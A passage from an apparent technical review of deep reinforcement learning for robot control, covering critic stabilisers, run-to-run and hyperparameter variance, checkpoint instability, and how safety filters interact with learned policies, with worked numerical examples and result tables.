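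Wu and colleagues therefore recommend one version of WarpSAC for each setting. They measured performance by the area under the learning curve, which reflects scores throughout training. Over five seeds, WarpSAC's area was 4.5 per cent larger than FlashSAC's across nine single-robot tasks and 23.1 per cent larger across fourteen parallel tasks. In a task where a humanoid moves a box, the success rate rose from 19.8 to 96.4 per cent. The version with one critic was less consistent when a G1 walked on rough ground, so a second critic can be useful even with plentiful data.

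The data explanation is plausible but not fully established. The single-robot learner makes one update per step and uses smaller batches, while the parallel learner makes two updates per 1,024 steps. Projection may help the single-robot learner because that learner makes far more updates per stored step, regardless of how varied its data is.

Zhuang and colleagues restrict how the critic can change, and leave its size alone. They freeze each large weight matrix W₀ at its random starting values and train only a correction made from two thin matrices:

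W = W₀ + BA

For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W₀ has about 4.2 million entries. At rank 96 (the inner dimension of the product BA), B and A together have about 490,000. The critic can still produce complicated functions, but each layer can move away from its starting point only in a limited number of directions.

In a small example, restricting the critic to small-rank corrections improved accuracy only when the critic learned from its own estimates. The task was a chain of 15 states, with data from a policy that moved at random. The unrestricted network was the most accurate when the critic trained on exact values. With bootstrapped targets, which are computed from the critic's own estimates, small-rank corrections were more accurate, and a rank of 1 was best.

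On standard tasks, Zhuang and colleagues compared their method with training all the weights and with removing most of the weights at random before training. The first three rows below cover seven simulated dog and humanoid tasks, and the last covers four walking tasks scored on a different scale. BRC is another design for large critics that uses layer normalisation and bins. All figures are average returns over five seeds.

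| Algorithm and critic size | All weights | Random removal | Low-rank correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with SimbaV2, 4.6 million | 701.1 | 607.3 | 701.3 |
| SAC with SimbaV2, 34.8 million | 719.7 | 731.2 | 777.2 |
| SAC with BRC, 135.9 million | 625.1 | 713.4 | 755.1 |
| FastTD3 with a version of SimbaV2, 70 million | 32.5 | 33.4 | 35.6 |

The low-rank correction barely changed the average for the smallest critic but improved it for all the larger ones, so SimbaV2's own limits don't seem to solve all the problems of larger critics. Why the correction helps is less clear than the small example suggests, because on one walking task the low-rank critic gave the highest return but not the lowest error on stored steps that Zhuang and colleagues kept out of training.

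### Is instability solved?

None of these results rules out occasional failed runs. Kim and colleagues plot averages over seeds with 95 per cent confidence intervals, but don't give the number of seeds in the text. Such an interval narrows with more runs, even if the worst runs remain just as bad. Wu and colleagues and Zhuang and colleagues report means and standard deviations over five seeds. Four runs that score 900 and one that scores 100 have a respectable mean of 740. If one run in ten failed, five runs would include no failures 59 per cent of the time.

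The three papers give no count of failed runs comparable to the one from Bu, Peng and colleagues. Higher averages don't always bring more consistent runs. With the larger SimbaV2 critic, the low-rank correction cut the standard deviation from 101 to 28 on a standing task but raised it from 78 to 105 on a walking task.

The evidence from outside simulators is narrow. FlashSAC and WarpSAC have both controlled a real G1, but only in walking and climbing stairs. Kim and colleagues describe the movement as stable and safe but don't give the number of trials or falls. The real stairs had different dimensions from those in training, so the policy coped with some change. But Kim and colleagues also observed that training without vision on the harder half of their simulated terrain led to aggressive movements.

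Many standard simulators are also deterministic, unlike real sensors and motors. In October 2026, Bordne and Biedenkapp tested how noise affects plasticity and divergence. They trained SAC on three simulated tasks for a million steps, adding random errors to either the observations or the actions. They compared plain SAC with versions that used layer normalisation, resets or both, over five seeds and at one, four or eight updates per step. For each version, they reported the update ratio that worked best.

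The stabilisers improved the final scores on the two harder tasks, running on four legs and walking as a humanoid. Averaged over all three tasks, the advantage of resets over plain SAC grew as the observations became noisier. Adding layer normalisation to resets worsened the results at every level of observation noise but improved them under action noise. Stabilisers that work well separately don't always work well together, and the best choice can depend on whether the noise is in the observations or the actions.

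None of the stabilisers fully protected the learner. On the humanoid task, all four versions ended with similar scores at an observation noise level of 0.05. On the four-legged task, most runs that failed to beat random actions had lost nearly all their plasticity, which may be both a cause and a result of failing to improve. On two-legged running, the easiest task, noise helped preserve plasticity, perhaps by preventing the learner from settling too early on a simple way of moving.

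Value divergence was the worst failure. On the four-legged task at a noise level of 0.05, plain SAC's value estimates grew dramatically and training never recovered. Plasticity loss alone tended to lower scores more gradually. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that for SAC in noisy environments, preventing divergence matters more than preventing overfitting to early data.

They didn't test SimbaV2, FlashSAC or WarpSAC, whose fixed bins would at least have kept the estimates within bounds. Kim and colleagues added random errors to the simulated sensor readings when training their walking robot, and FlashSAC still learned to climb stairs. But they used one set of noise levels, so the result doesn't show how much more noise FlashSAC could tolerate.

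## How much do trained policies differ between settings, seeds and checkpoints?

Training runs can produce policies of different quality even when the critic's values stay within bounds. The return depends heavily on the hyperparameters, the settings an engineer fixes before training. Changing only the seed can make a successful run fail. Even within one run, the policy can change a good deal between checkpoints, the copies saved at intervals during training.

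### Same settings, different seeds

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, gave the best-known demonstration of how much results can vary between seeds. They trained a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves were so far apart that a reader could have thought they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016.

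That p-value is probably too small. There are only 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so even the most lopsided split would occur by chance about 0.8 per cent of the time. The test also covered the whole of training, and neighbouring points on a learning curve are not independent. The warning still mattered because, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out, all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, so some of the improvements in those papers could have been luck.

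This experiment used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an on-policy forerunner of PPO, so large differences between seeds also occur in on-policy learning. Henderson and colleagues also compared several algorithms at their default settings. The table gives average returns with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Task | DDPG (off-policy) | PPO (on-policy) | TRPO (on-policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
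| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) | 1,255 (999 to 1,464) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) |
| Walker2d | 1,582 (901 to 2,174) | 2,926 (2,514 to 3,361) | 3,072 (2,957 to 3,183) |

On Hopper, the upper end of DDPG's interval is almost four times the lower end, while the intervals for PPO and TRPO are narrow. On HalfCheetah, PPO's interval is wider relative to its average than DDPG's is.

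Returns also differed between implementations of the same algorithm. Three published implementations of DDPG with the same network size achieved returns of 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573 on HalfCheetah. An engineer who knows only that a policy was trained with DDPG can't predict its return even roughly.

### What five runs can miss

If one training run in five fails, about a third of five-seed experiments (0.8⁵ = 0.33) will include no failures and make the algorithm look reliable. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure requires 14 runs, or 59 if only one run in 20 fails.

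The same arithmetic explains how two groups of runs of one algorithm can look like results from two different algorithms. Suppose a successful run scores 1,000, a failed run scores 0, and the true average is 800. The averages of two groups of five runs will then differ by at least 200 in 68 per cent of cases, and by at least 400 in 22 per cent. A gap of 400 is half the true average, so it would look like a major advance.

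Henderson and colleagues noted that researchers sometimes reported only the best of several runs. If each run independently has a one-in-five chance of failing, the best four of five runs include no failure 74 per cent of the time, and the best three include none 94 per cent of the time.

One in five is not an extreme rate. Bu, Peng and colleagues had to stop almost half of their Walker2d runs, although they had chosen a critic design that often diverges. In *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) saw a similar split between success and failure when they trained a variant of SAC with an ensemble of critics for 8 million steps, with five seeds per setting. On Ant, the four-legged robot, several settings produced returns above 20,000 with some seeds and almost nothing with others.

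One of these settings had an average return of 5,006 and a standard deviation of 10,036. Four runs at 0 and one at 25,000 would give almost the same figures, 5,000 and 10,000. The standard deviation of five non-negative scores (dividing by five) is at most twice their average, and it reaches that limit only when four of the scores are 0. The ratio of standard deviation to average is close to 2 in 12 of the 25 settings Zhang and colleagues list for Ant, so a single run probably earned nearly all of the return in each of those 12.

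The returns of established methods also varied in these experiments. On HalfCheetah, TD3 returned 16,733 with a standard deviation of 6,978, and SAC returned 13,795 with one of 4,451. The difference between the two returns is smaller than either standard deviation.

### Measuring sensitivity to settings

Deep reinforcement learning algorithms have many settings, and a bad choice can stop them from learning. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) count 16 hyperparameters in DQN, without including the size and shape of the networks, and 25 on the same basis in Rainbow, a later algorithm that combines several improvements to DQN. Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG failed to learn on HalfCheetah when they multiplied the rewards by less than 0.01, even though multiplying every reward by the same positive number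 doesn't change which policy is best.

Adkins and colleagues define sensitivity as the performance an algorithm loses when one setting has to serve every task. Returns on different tasks have different scales, so they first convert each one to a score:

score = (return − 5th percentile) / (95th percentile − 5th percentile)

The percentiles come from all the runs on that task, across algorithms and settings. If they are 1,000 and 5,000, a return of 4,000 becomes 0.75. Then

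sensitivity = average over tasks of the best score on each task − best average score of any single setting

Suppose an engineer tries three settings on two tasks.

| Setting | Walking | Grasping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

With separate tuning, the engineer uses A for walking and B for grasping, and the average score is 0.95. If the engineer must use one setting for both tasks, C is best, with an average of 0.75. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.20, or 21 per cent of the tuned score.

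Zhang and colleagues report a more extreme case. One of their settings controls how much each critic learns from its own estimates rather than the lowest estimate in the ensemble. When the critics all learned from the lowest estimate, the return was 14,045 on Ant and 4,199 on HalfCheetah. When each critic used only its own estimates, the return on HalfCheetah rose to 16,609, but every run on Ant collapsed. Three intermediate values gave middling returns on both tasks. Dividing each return by the best one for that task gives the best single value an average of 0.63 across the two tasks, so the sensitivity is 0.37.

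Researchers also use "sensitivity" for how sharply performance changes with a setting on a single task. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends plotting performance against the setting and looking for a wide, flat top. An algorithm can pass this test on every task and still have high sensitivity in Adkins and colleagues' sense. For example, learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001 might all work on one task, and rates from 0.01 to 0.1 on another. Each curve would have a flat top, but no single rate would work for both tasks.

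An algorithm that scores 0.1 everywhere has a sensitivity of 0, so Adkins and colleagues plot sensitivity against the tuned score. In more than 4.3 million runs, they tested PPO with several ways of rescaling its observations, value targets and advantages (estimates of how much better an action is than the policy's average). The variants that improved PPO's tuned score also raised its sensitivity, so part of their apparent benefit came from tuning each task separately. The same could be true of the stabilisers in current off-policy methods, but the experiment did not test them.

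### Are off-policy methods harder to tune?

*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for continuous control that count against the view, held by many engineers, that off-policy methods are harder to tune than PPO. That view is plausible because bootstrapped values can diverge. The paper compares SAC, six variants of it and PPO on 14 tasks, in about 27,000 training runs. It samples settings from a fixed region rather than tuning each algorithm, and studies the whole range of results.

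Sensitivity is divided by the average of the best scores on each task, so that an algorithm whose best scores are low doesn't look robust merely because its scores have little room to fall. The table shows the results for the seven tasks with continuous actions.

| Algorithm | Relative sensitivity | Share of the tuned score that one setting keeps |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-λ-R | 0.138 | 86% |
| SAC | 0.175 | 83% |
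| PPO | 0.379 | 62% |

SAC-λ-R trains its critic on targets that combine the rewards from a sequence of stored steps with a bootstrapped estimate. Older versions of the policy chose the later actions in that sequence, which biases the target, and the algorithm doesn't correct for this. SAC-λ-R still had the highest tuned score and the lowest relative sensitivity of the three algorithms.

Kleuker and colleagues also chose the setting that did best across all tasks but one and tested it on the remaining task, which is closer to what an engineer with a new robot has to do. SAC-λ-R kept about 75 per cent of its tuned score, while PPO kept less than half.

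The comparison favours SAC because Kleuker and colleagues centred the region of settings on a configuration they had tuned for SAC. They warn that moving the centre could change the order of the methods. A region centred on good settings for PPO might have made PPO look much better. On the seven tasks with discrete actions, SAC's relative sensitivity was also higher, at roughly 20 to 30 per cent, and two variants that reduced it still did not match PPO.

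Older evidence also counts against treating PPO as the safe choice. When Henderson and colleagues replaced PPO's small policy network with a larger one without changing anything else, its return on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61, while DDPG's fell only from 1,632 to 1,419. With the larger network, each update changed PPO's policy about 34 times as much, so other settings probably needed adjusting too.

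Off-policy methods are therefore not always harder to tune than on-policy methods, and SAC may not be harder to tune on continuous tasks. But sensitivity is calculated from averages over seeds, so an algorithm that is easy to tune can still have occasional failed runs.

### Why runs of the same actor-critic differ

*Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports over 33,000 experiments on a simulated pump, run to find out which parts of an actor-critic make its runs differ. The simulation uses data from a drinking water plant in Alberta, where the real pump flushes the filters. At each step, the learner chooses three numbers for a conventional controller, which then runs the pump for 55 simulated seconds to keep the flow at a target rate. The reward falls as the flow moves away from the target, with deviations weighted five times as heavily when the flow is more than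 5 per cent above it.

Each run lasted 5,000 steps, and each configuration had ten seeds. Shah and colleagues measured how much the runs differed using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the average. A value of 0.1 means the runs typically differ from their average by about 10 per cent.

The task has no changing state, so the value of an action is simply its expected immediate reward. The critic learns it by ordinary curve fitting, without bootstrapping, and its values can't diverge through the deadly triad. Runs with the same settings still differed widely, and several results point to the critic's errors as a major cause:

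- Larger critics, with 256 units per layer instead of 64, gave more consistent runs at every learning rate tested.
- Runs also became more consistent when the actor's update used a mixture of the critic's estimate and the reward the learner had received. The best results came from giving the received reward a weight of 0.9.
- Training the critic at each step until its error fell below a threshold worked better than a fixed number of updates. With one critic update and ten actor updates per step, the variation between runs was up to 11 times as large.

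Shah and colleagues explain that the actor picks up the critic's error at every update, and that the damage appears mainly as variation between runs and less in the average score. Some runs do well and others fail, so an average score can hide a critic that is too inaccurate.

The form of the policy's randomness often mattered more than the choice of algorithm. SAC usually draws an action from a bell curve and squashes it into the allowed range. On this task, several other configurations had higher rewards and more consistent runs. The beta distribution, which only produces actions within the allowed range, gave the best results. When Shah and colleagues raised the number of actor updates per step from 1 to 30, SAC's runs became four times as variable when it used an ordinary bell curve, but more consistent when it used the beta distribution.

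For three of PPO's four configurations, no other configuration had both a higher average reward and less variation between runs. This is compatible with the results of Kleuker and colleagues, who measured how well one setting works across several tasks, which an experiment on a single task can't show. PPO also had an advantage specific to this problem, because it didn't need a critic to estimate the values of actions. Shah and colleagues expect their findings about the policy's randomness to carry over to tasks with changing states. They are less sure that the best mixture of rewards and estimates will carry over, since returns collected over many steps are much noisier than a single reward.

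### Settings and seeds in learning from fixed datasets

In the largest study of tuning, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 fixed datasets, using nearly a million hours of processor time. Half of the datasets came from robot and navigation tasks with continuous actions, and half from Atari games. Some of the algorithms learn values from rewards, while others mainly imitate the recorded actions. Because the policies learned from fixed datasets, and some mainly by imitation, the results apply only indirectly to SAC or TD3 in their usual form.

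For most combinations of algorithm and dataset, Omi and colleagues tried about 200 settings and tested each final policy over 100 episodes. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and a score of 1 to the average return in the dataset.

With settings based on the original papers, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) did better than implicit Q-learning (IQL) on the 49 datasets used for this comparison, but after tuning, IQL did better. Most of the improvement in scores on continuous tasks came within the first 25 to 50 tuning trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A researcher who stops after 50 trials may therefore have good policies but draw the wrong conclusion about which algorithm is better.

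The ranking of algorithms also depended on the datasets. When Omi and colleagues randomly drew ten of the continuous-control datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both of their measures about a quarter of the time. With 20 datasets, this happened 15 per cent of the time. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) came last on continuous tasks and third on Atari.

They also compared the effects of settings and seeds in 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92 per cent of the combinations, or 83 per cent after they removed outlying settings. But among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so although tuning can find a group of good settings, changing the seed then affects the score about as much as switching between those settings.

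Usually only one to three settings had much influence on an algorithm, but which settings these were often changed between environments. On Atari, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. On continuous tasks, the discount factor mattered most for BCQ. For ReBRAC, a method derived from TD3, the most influential setting on these tasks was the strength of the penalty that keeps the actor close to the data. For an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions, the learning rate mattered most overall, but sequence length mattered more on one of the kitchen tasks. Tuning only the learning rate may therefore miss the most influential setting.

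Good settings still transfer between environments to some extent. Omi and colleagues took the best tenth of the settings for each environment in a group and used the median value of each hyperparameter as a new default. They tested these defaults for six algorithms on 25 held-out environments. The average of the middle half of the scores was 0.47 with a software library's defaults, 0.70 with the new ones and 0.93 with full tuning.

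The gap between 0.70 and 0.93 is hard to close on a real machine. Testing 200 policies for 100 episodes each takes 20,000 episodes. At one minute per episode, that is two weeks of continuous operation for one algorithm on one task, and many of the policies would be bad.

### From one checkpoint to the next

Training normally continues after a policy has become good, and the next update can make it worse. Researchers picture this with a return landscape, in which each point on the ground is one choice of the policy's weights and the height is the return. A small change to the weights changes the return only slightly where the surface is smooth, but it can take the policy from a high return to a very low one where the surface has many narrow ridges and pits. *Policy optimization in a noisy neighborhood*, by Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, studies these landscapes for continuous control. *Moments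 Matter* (2026), a paper on more stable training, cites it.

A policy's actions can change even faster than its return. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied learners such as DQN that choose the action with the highest estimated value. That action changed in a large fraction of states within a handful of updates. They consider noisy network updates the most likely cause, and suggest that the changes may help by making the learner try different actions.

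As in the earlier example of braking and accelerating, a small difference in how the two estimates change is enough to reverse the choice. This hardly affects the return if the actions really are almost equally good. But if the critic gives similar estimates to actions that differ greatly in value, the car may brake at one checkpoint and accelerate into the wall at the next. The actor in DDPG or SAC will often change more gradually, because its weights have to shift towards a new action, but it is still trained using the gradient of a critic that changes at every update.

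*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how much a trained policy's weights can change before it fails at its task. The researchers randomly altered the weights of 64 copies of a policy, increasing the size of the alterations until half of the copies failed. They compared PPO with evolutionary methods. Policies from one of these methods, an evolution strategy, withstood alterations 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's did, depending on how the researchers defined failure. An evolution strategy tests randomly altered copies of a policy throughout training, which may lead it to policies that tolerate such changes.

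The analysis included only checkpoints that could do the task. This excluded 27 per cent of PPO's checkpoints on the last five tasks, but only 3 per cent of those from a genetic algorithm. The learners trained on one task after another, so ordinary training on a single task might produce fewer failed checkpoints. Random alterations also differ from real updates, which follow a gradient, and the figures for SAC or TD3 could be quite different.

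Published scores often hide the variation between checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues average the last quarter of a run's evaluations, Adkins and colleagues average the whole run, and Soffair and Katz take the best score in each run. Suppose a policy's return alternates between 1,000 and 200 from one checkpoint to the next. The average is 600 and the best score is 1,000, but a robot would run a single checkpoint, with a return of either 1,000 or 200.

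If an engineer saves many checkpoints and uses the one with the best test result, that result will tend to be too high, for the same reason that the highest of several estimated action values tends to be too high. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each test result has an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −100 and +100 points. By Thrun and Schwartz's formula, the best result will be on average 100 × 19/21, or about 90 points, above the true return. With the best of 200 equally good settings, the average excess would be about 99 points. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new episodes gives an estimate without this bias, but that estimate applies only to that checkpoint, not to versions trained further.

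## Does a safety filter need a reasonable policy beneath it?

A perfect filter keeps a system safe under any task policy, although whether the system completes its task still depends on the policy. Real filters miss some unsafe actions, and how many they miss depends on how often the policy proposes such actions and which ones it proposes.

### The perfect filter

Oh and colleagues base their definition of a perfect filter on the largest safe set, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. If the earlier car can brake but not steer, this set contains every state in which the car, moving at speed v, is at least v²/16 metres from the obstacle.

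No fixed policy can guarantee safety from a state outside the largest safe set, because that set already includes every state that a fixed policy could keep safe.

An action counts as safe if every state it might lead to lies in the set. In every state of the set, a perfect filter φ does two things:

- It outputs a safe action φ(s, a), whatever action a the task policy proposes.
- It leaves a unchanged if a is already safe.

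The earlier car filter with full braking meets both conditions. The version with gentle braking would also keep the car safe but would reject some harmless proposals, so it meets only the first.

### Why safety does not depend on the policy

Oh and colleagues proved three results for a learner that trains and runs behind the same perfect filter:

1. Whatever sequence of task policies the learning algorithm produces, the system never leaves the largest safe set.
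2. If the algorithm is certain to converge on ordinary tasks with fixed rules and bounded rewards, it also converges with the filter in place.
3. If a policy's return comes within ε of the best possible in the filtered task, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any safe policy could earn.

The proof of safety uses the same step-by-step argument as the car example. Every action the filter outputs leads to another state in the set. This holds regardless of how the proposed action came about, even if the critic diverged, the seed was unlucky, or someone trained the policy to crash on purpose.

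Convergence follows because the learner can treat the filter as part of the environment. Proposing action a in state s always has the same consequences as executing φ(s, a), so the filtered task is itself a reinforcement learning task.

For the third result, Oh and colleagues compare the Bellman backups of two tasks, one restricted to safe actions and one with the filter. Suppose that in some state braking is worth 5, coasting is worth 7, and accelerating is unsafe. In the restricted task, the policy can get at most 7. In the filtered task, the learner may also propose accelerating, but the filter turns this into braking, so the three proposals are worth 5, 7 and 5, and the maximum is still 7. The two maxima are equal in every state, so the tasks have the same backup. The backup is a contraction, so they have the same optimal values.

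Contrary to common belief, the result shows that a filter need not reduce performance in the long run, provided the second condition holds. The gentle-braking filter would rule out some fast but safe driving, and no amount of training could recover it. The result also compares the filtered policy only with safe policies, so an unfiltered policy that takes risks may get more reward.

### What the assumptions demand

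Besides some technical conditions, the theorem assumes that:

- the largest safe set is not empty, and every episode starts in it;
- the environment and the rewards follow fixed rules, and the rewards are bounded;
- a perfect filter exists and does not change over time.

Some systems do not meet even the requirement of a non-empty set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) describes a system whose state at each step is Gaussian noise. The noise is unbounded, so the system eventually leaves any bounded region. If the region extends three standard deviations either side of zero, the chance of leaving is 0.27 per cent per step but 93 per cent over 1,000 steps. An engineer who wants a categorical guarantee therefore has to assume a limit on disturbances such as gusts, bumps and sensor errors, and the guarantee no longer holds if a disturbance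 exceeds that limit.

The convergence result is of little help for the algorithms discussed so far, because it only carries over a guarantee that the algorithm must already have, as tabular Q-learning does. DDPG, TD3 and SAC have no general convergence guarantee when neural networks represent the values. A critic can diverge even with a perfect filter, in which case the system would stay safe but do its job badly.

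The assumption that the filter never changes also matters, because engineers often improve a filter while the policy is still training, and each change alters the task the policy has been learning.

### Safe but useless

Suppose a robot moves along a line of cells towards a goal behind a wall. Cell 10 is the last safe one, and the way round the wall starts at cell 4. A poor policy always proposes one step forward. If the filter's fallback is to stay put, the robot reaches cell 10 and stalls there permanently. If the fallback moves three cells back, the robot goes from 10 to 7, steps forward to 10, and repeats. It never crashes, but it never reaches the goal either. The intervention rate at the wall is 100 per cent in the first case and 25 per cent in the second, although the policy is the same.

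Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much worse a policy does when it is trained without its filter. They used PPO with five seeds to train policies to fly a simulated drone along a figure of eight in five seconds, and tested them from 100 starting states. Their filter predicts the drone's motion with an accurate model and makes the smallest change to each action that keeps the drone within its limits.

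A policy trained without the filter or a penalty broke the limits on 82.8 per cent of its training steps. When the filter was switched on for the tests, the policy never broke them. This is close to what the theorem describes, where the system is safe even though the policy is thoroughly unsafe.

But the unaware policy's return dropped from 222.1 without the filter to 200.2 with it, out of a possible 250. Part of the loss was unavoidable because the figure of eight extended slightly beyond the permitted area, but a policy trained with the filter scored 214.1, so a better match between policy and filter could recover much of the loss. The unaware policy's commands also changed more abruptly, averaging 16.4 on a measure of jerkiness, compared with 7.5 for the policy trained with the filter.

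Penalizing violations during training also helped. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained without the filter but subtracted a small penalty for every violation, the return behind the filter was 210.3 and the jerkiness only 4.7. On a real drone, the unaware policy scored 263.5 out of 375, a policy trained with a violation penalty scored 311.7, and the best policy trained with the filter scored 316.1. Most of the improvement came from training the policy to stay within the limits, whichever method was used.

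### How unsafe proposals multiply a filter's mistakes

Now suppose the filter misses 1 per cent of unsafe proposals. The expected number of misses is

steps × share of proposals that are unsafe × miss rate

If a filter misses 1 per cent of unsafe proposals, the expected number of misses over 1,000 steps is 0.01 for a policy that makes one unsafe proposal in 1,000, and 2 for a policy that makes one in five. If the misses were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 1 per cent for the first policy and 86 per cent for the second. To make the second policy as safe as the first, the filter would have to miss only one unsafe proposal in 20,000.

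Misses are not independent, because a filter makes the same mistake whenever the same state and action come up. Suppose the careless policy's 200 unsafe proposals come in ten groups of 20, each a series of attempts to get through the same gap, and the filter either catches a whole group or misses all of it. The expected number of misses is still 2, but the chance of at least one falls to about 10 per cent. If the filter misses a group, it also approves every further attempt at that gap.

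A more serious problem is that the policy can change the filter's miss rate. Suppose a robot can take a safe detour with a reward of 10 or try any of 100 versions of an unsafe shortcut. The filter blocks 99 of them, and a blocked attempt earns 9 because of the delay. The version it misses earns 15, but one time in ten it leads to a crash that subtracts 20, so its average reward is 13. If a policy picked shortcuts at random, the filter would miss 1 per cent of them, but a policy trained for reward learns to choose the version that averages 13, which raises the miss rate to 100 per cent.

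The same mechanism leads an actor to actions its critic overrates. For it to happen with a filter, the learner must come across the gap in the filter while exploring, the gap must lead to higher rewards than the safe alternatives, and the penalty for failure must not cancel the gain. If the penalty for the crash in the example were 60, the shortcut would be worth 9 and the learner would take the detour. A delayed crash deters less. At γ = 0.99, a crash 200 steps later counts for only 13 per cent of its penalty.

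### The same filter under different policies

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested one filter with several policies. Their four-legged robots play a game in which an attacker tries to reach a line before time runs out and a defender tries to stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

Their method, Safety to Competence (S2C), first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the task policies with that filter active, using a multi-agent version of PPO. The comparison methods use the same algorithm without the filter. One ends the episode at a violation, another subtracts a penalty, and the other two, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, try to keep the expected number of violations within a limit. Wu and colleagues then tested each policy with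 and without the filter. The table gives percentages averaged over five seeds.

| Training method | Safe episodes, no filter | Safe episodes, filter | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 69.7 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 46.0 |
| Penalty | 68.9 | 76.6 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| CPO | 46.9 | 71.4 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 67.6 | 75.7 | 63.0 | 49.5 |
| S2C | not tested | 87.9 | not tested | 77.5 |

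A perfect filter would have produced 100 per cent in the second column. With this filter, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 12.1 per cent for S2C to 30.9 per cent for the policy trained with early termination, which was no safer with the filter than without it. Reckless opponents may have caused some of these failures, since the count includes every episode in which the robot's margin turned negative. But all the policies faced a similar mix of opponents, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference between policies.

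S2C's policies could have learned to exploit the filter's errors during training, yet they were still the safest. This is evidence against the idea that training behind an imperfect filter always teaches a policy to exploit it. But a violation lost the game immediately, so the policies had little to gain from one. The result could be different in a task where an unsafe shortcut usually increases reward.

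Adding the filter after training lowered the win rates of three of the four comparison policies by between 10 and 22 percentage points. The filter had less effect in a second, symmetric game, in which both robots try to reach the other's line. It changed win rates there by at most 7.4 points and sometimes raised them. The safest policy in that game, PPO-Lagrangian with the filter, was safe in 91.5 per cent of episodes but won only 44.6 per cent. S2C was safe in 90.0 per cent and won 76.5 per cent. Wu and colleagues think the comparison policies lose because they keep proposing unsafe actions and triggering overrides, but they did not report intervention rates, which would have tested this directly.

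The robots also played against a person, ten times in each role. S2C scored in seven attacks and was safe in eight. The policy trained with early termination, running without a filter, scored in five and was safe in six. Ten games are too few to separate seven successes from five. The clearest result was from CPO's defender, which had no violations in ten games but never stopped the attacker.

Wu and colleagues extended the separation theorem to two-player zero-sum games. If two policies are in equilibrium behind perfect filters, so that neither player can do better by changing policy, they are also in equilibrium in the original game as long as both players keep to safe policies. A player with a better safe policy could have submitted it to its filter, which would have left every action unchanged. The argument doesn't cover an opponent who is willing to use unsafe policies.

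### Filters that assume a particular policy

A perfect safety filter checks whether at least one policy could avoid failure after an action. Some filters instead check whether one particular policy would avoid failure, so their result can change when that policy changes.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic of this kind. It estimates the discounted probability of failure after an action, assuming that a given policy π chooses all the later ones:

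Q_safe(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure state; otherwise γ_safe · average of Q_safe(s′, a′), with a′ chosen by π

The filter then rejects every action with a score above a threshold, and the policy picks from the rest. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, and a cautious move takes a drone to a place near a wall where the current policy crashes 30 per cent of the time. If we ignore the discount, the move scores 0.3 and the filter rejects it. If the policy improves until it crashes from there only 1 per cent of the time, the same move scores 0.01 and passes, even though the drone and the wall haven't changed.

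The reverse case is dangerous. If the critic learned its score of 0.01 under a careful policy, and further training produces a policy that crashes 30 per cent of the time, the filter will keep approving the move until someone retrains the critic. A filter like this needs a reasonable policy beneath it, and that policy must still behave as it did when the critic was trained. Policies trained by the actor-critic loop often change too much to meet this condition.

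Srinivasan and colleagues were more concerned about the critic becoming too pessimistic. A replay buffer contains many steps from early, nearly random policies, so even careful actions may appear to lead to accidents. They therefore trained the critic on the behaviour of policies it was already constraining. Such a policy is likely to keep behaving safely after a safe action, which makes the critic's estimates less pessimistic. This is circular, because the critic's predictions are right only if it also blocks the right actions later.

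Training has two stages. The policy and critic first learn in a setting where failures are acceptable, such as a simulator. The policy then learns a new task while the critic limits its actions. The new task may lead the policy into states that policies in the first stage rarely visited, and the critic's scores there are guesses about the behaviour of a policy it was not trained on.

Discounting can also make the filter miss distant failures. With γ_safe = 0.9, a failure certain to happen in 25 steps scores 0.9²⁵ = 0.07, which is below a threshold of 0.1, so the filter does not intervene. A γ_safe closer to 1 would catch this failure, but the critic would then depend on longer chains of bootstrapped estimates.

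A filter can also depend on a policy without depending on the task policy. Let V(s) be the smallest margin the system will ever have if a fixed policy π takes over in state s. In a deterministic system,

V(s) = min( g(s), V(s′) )

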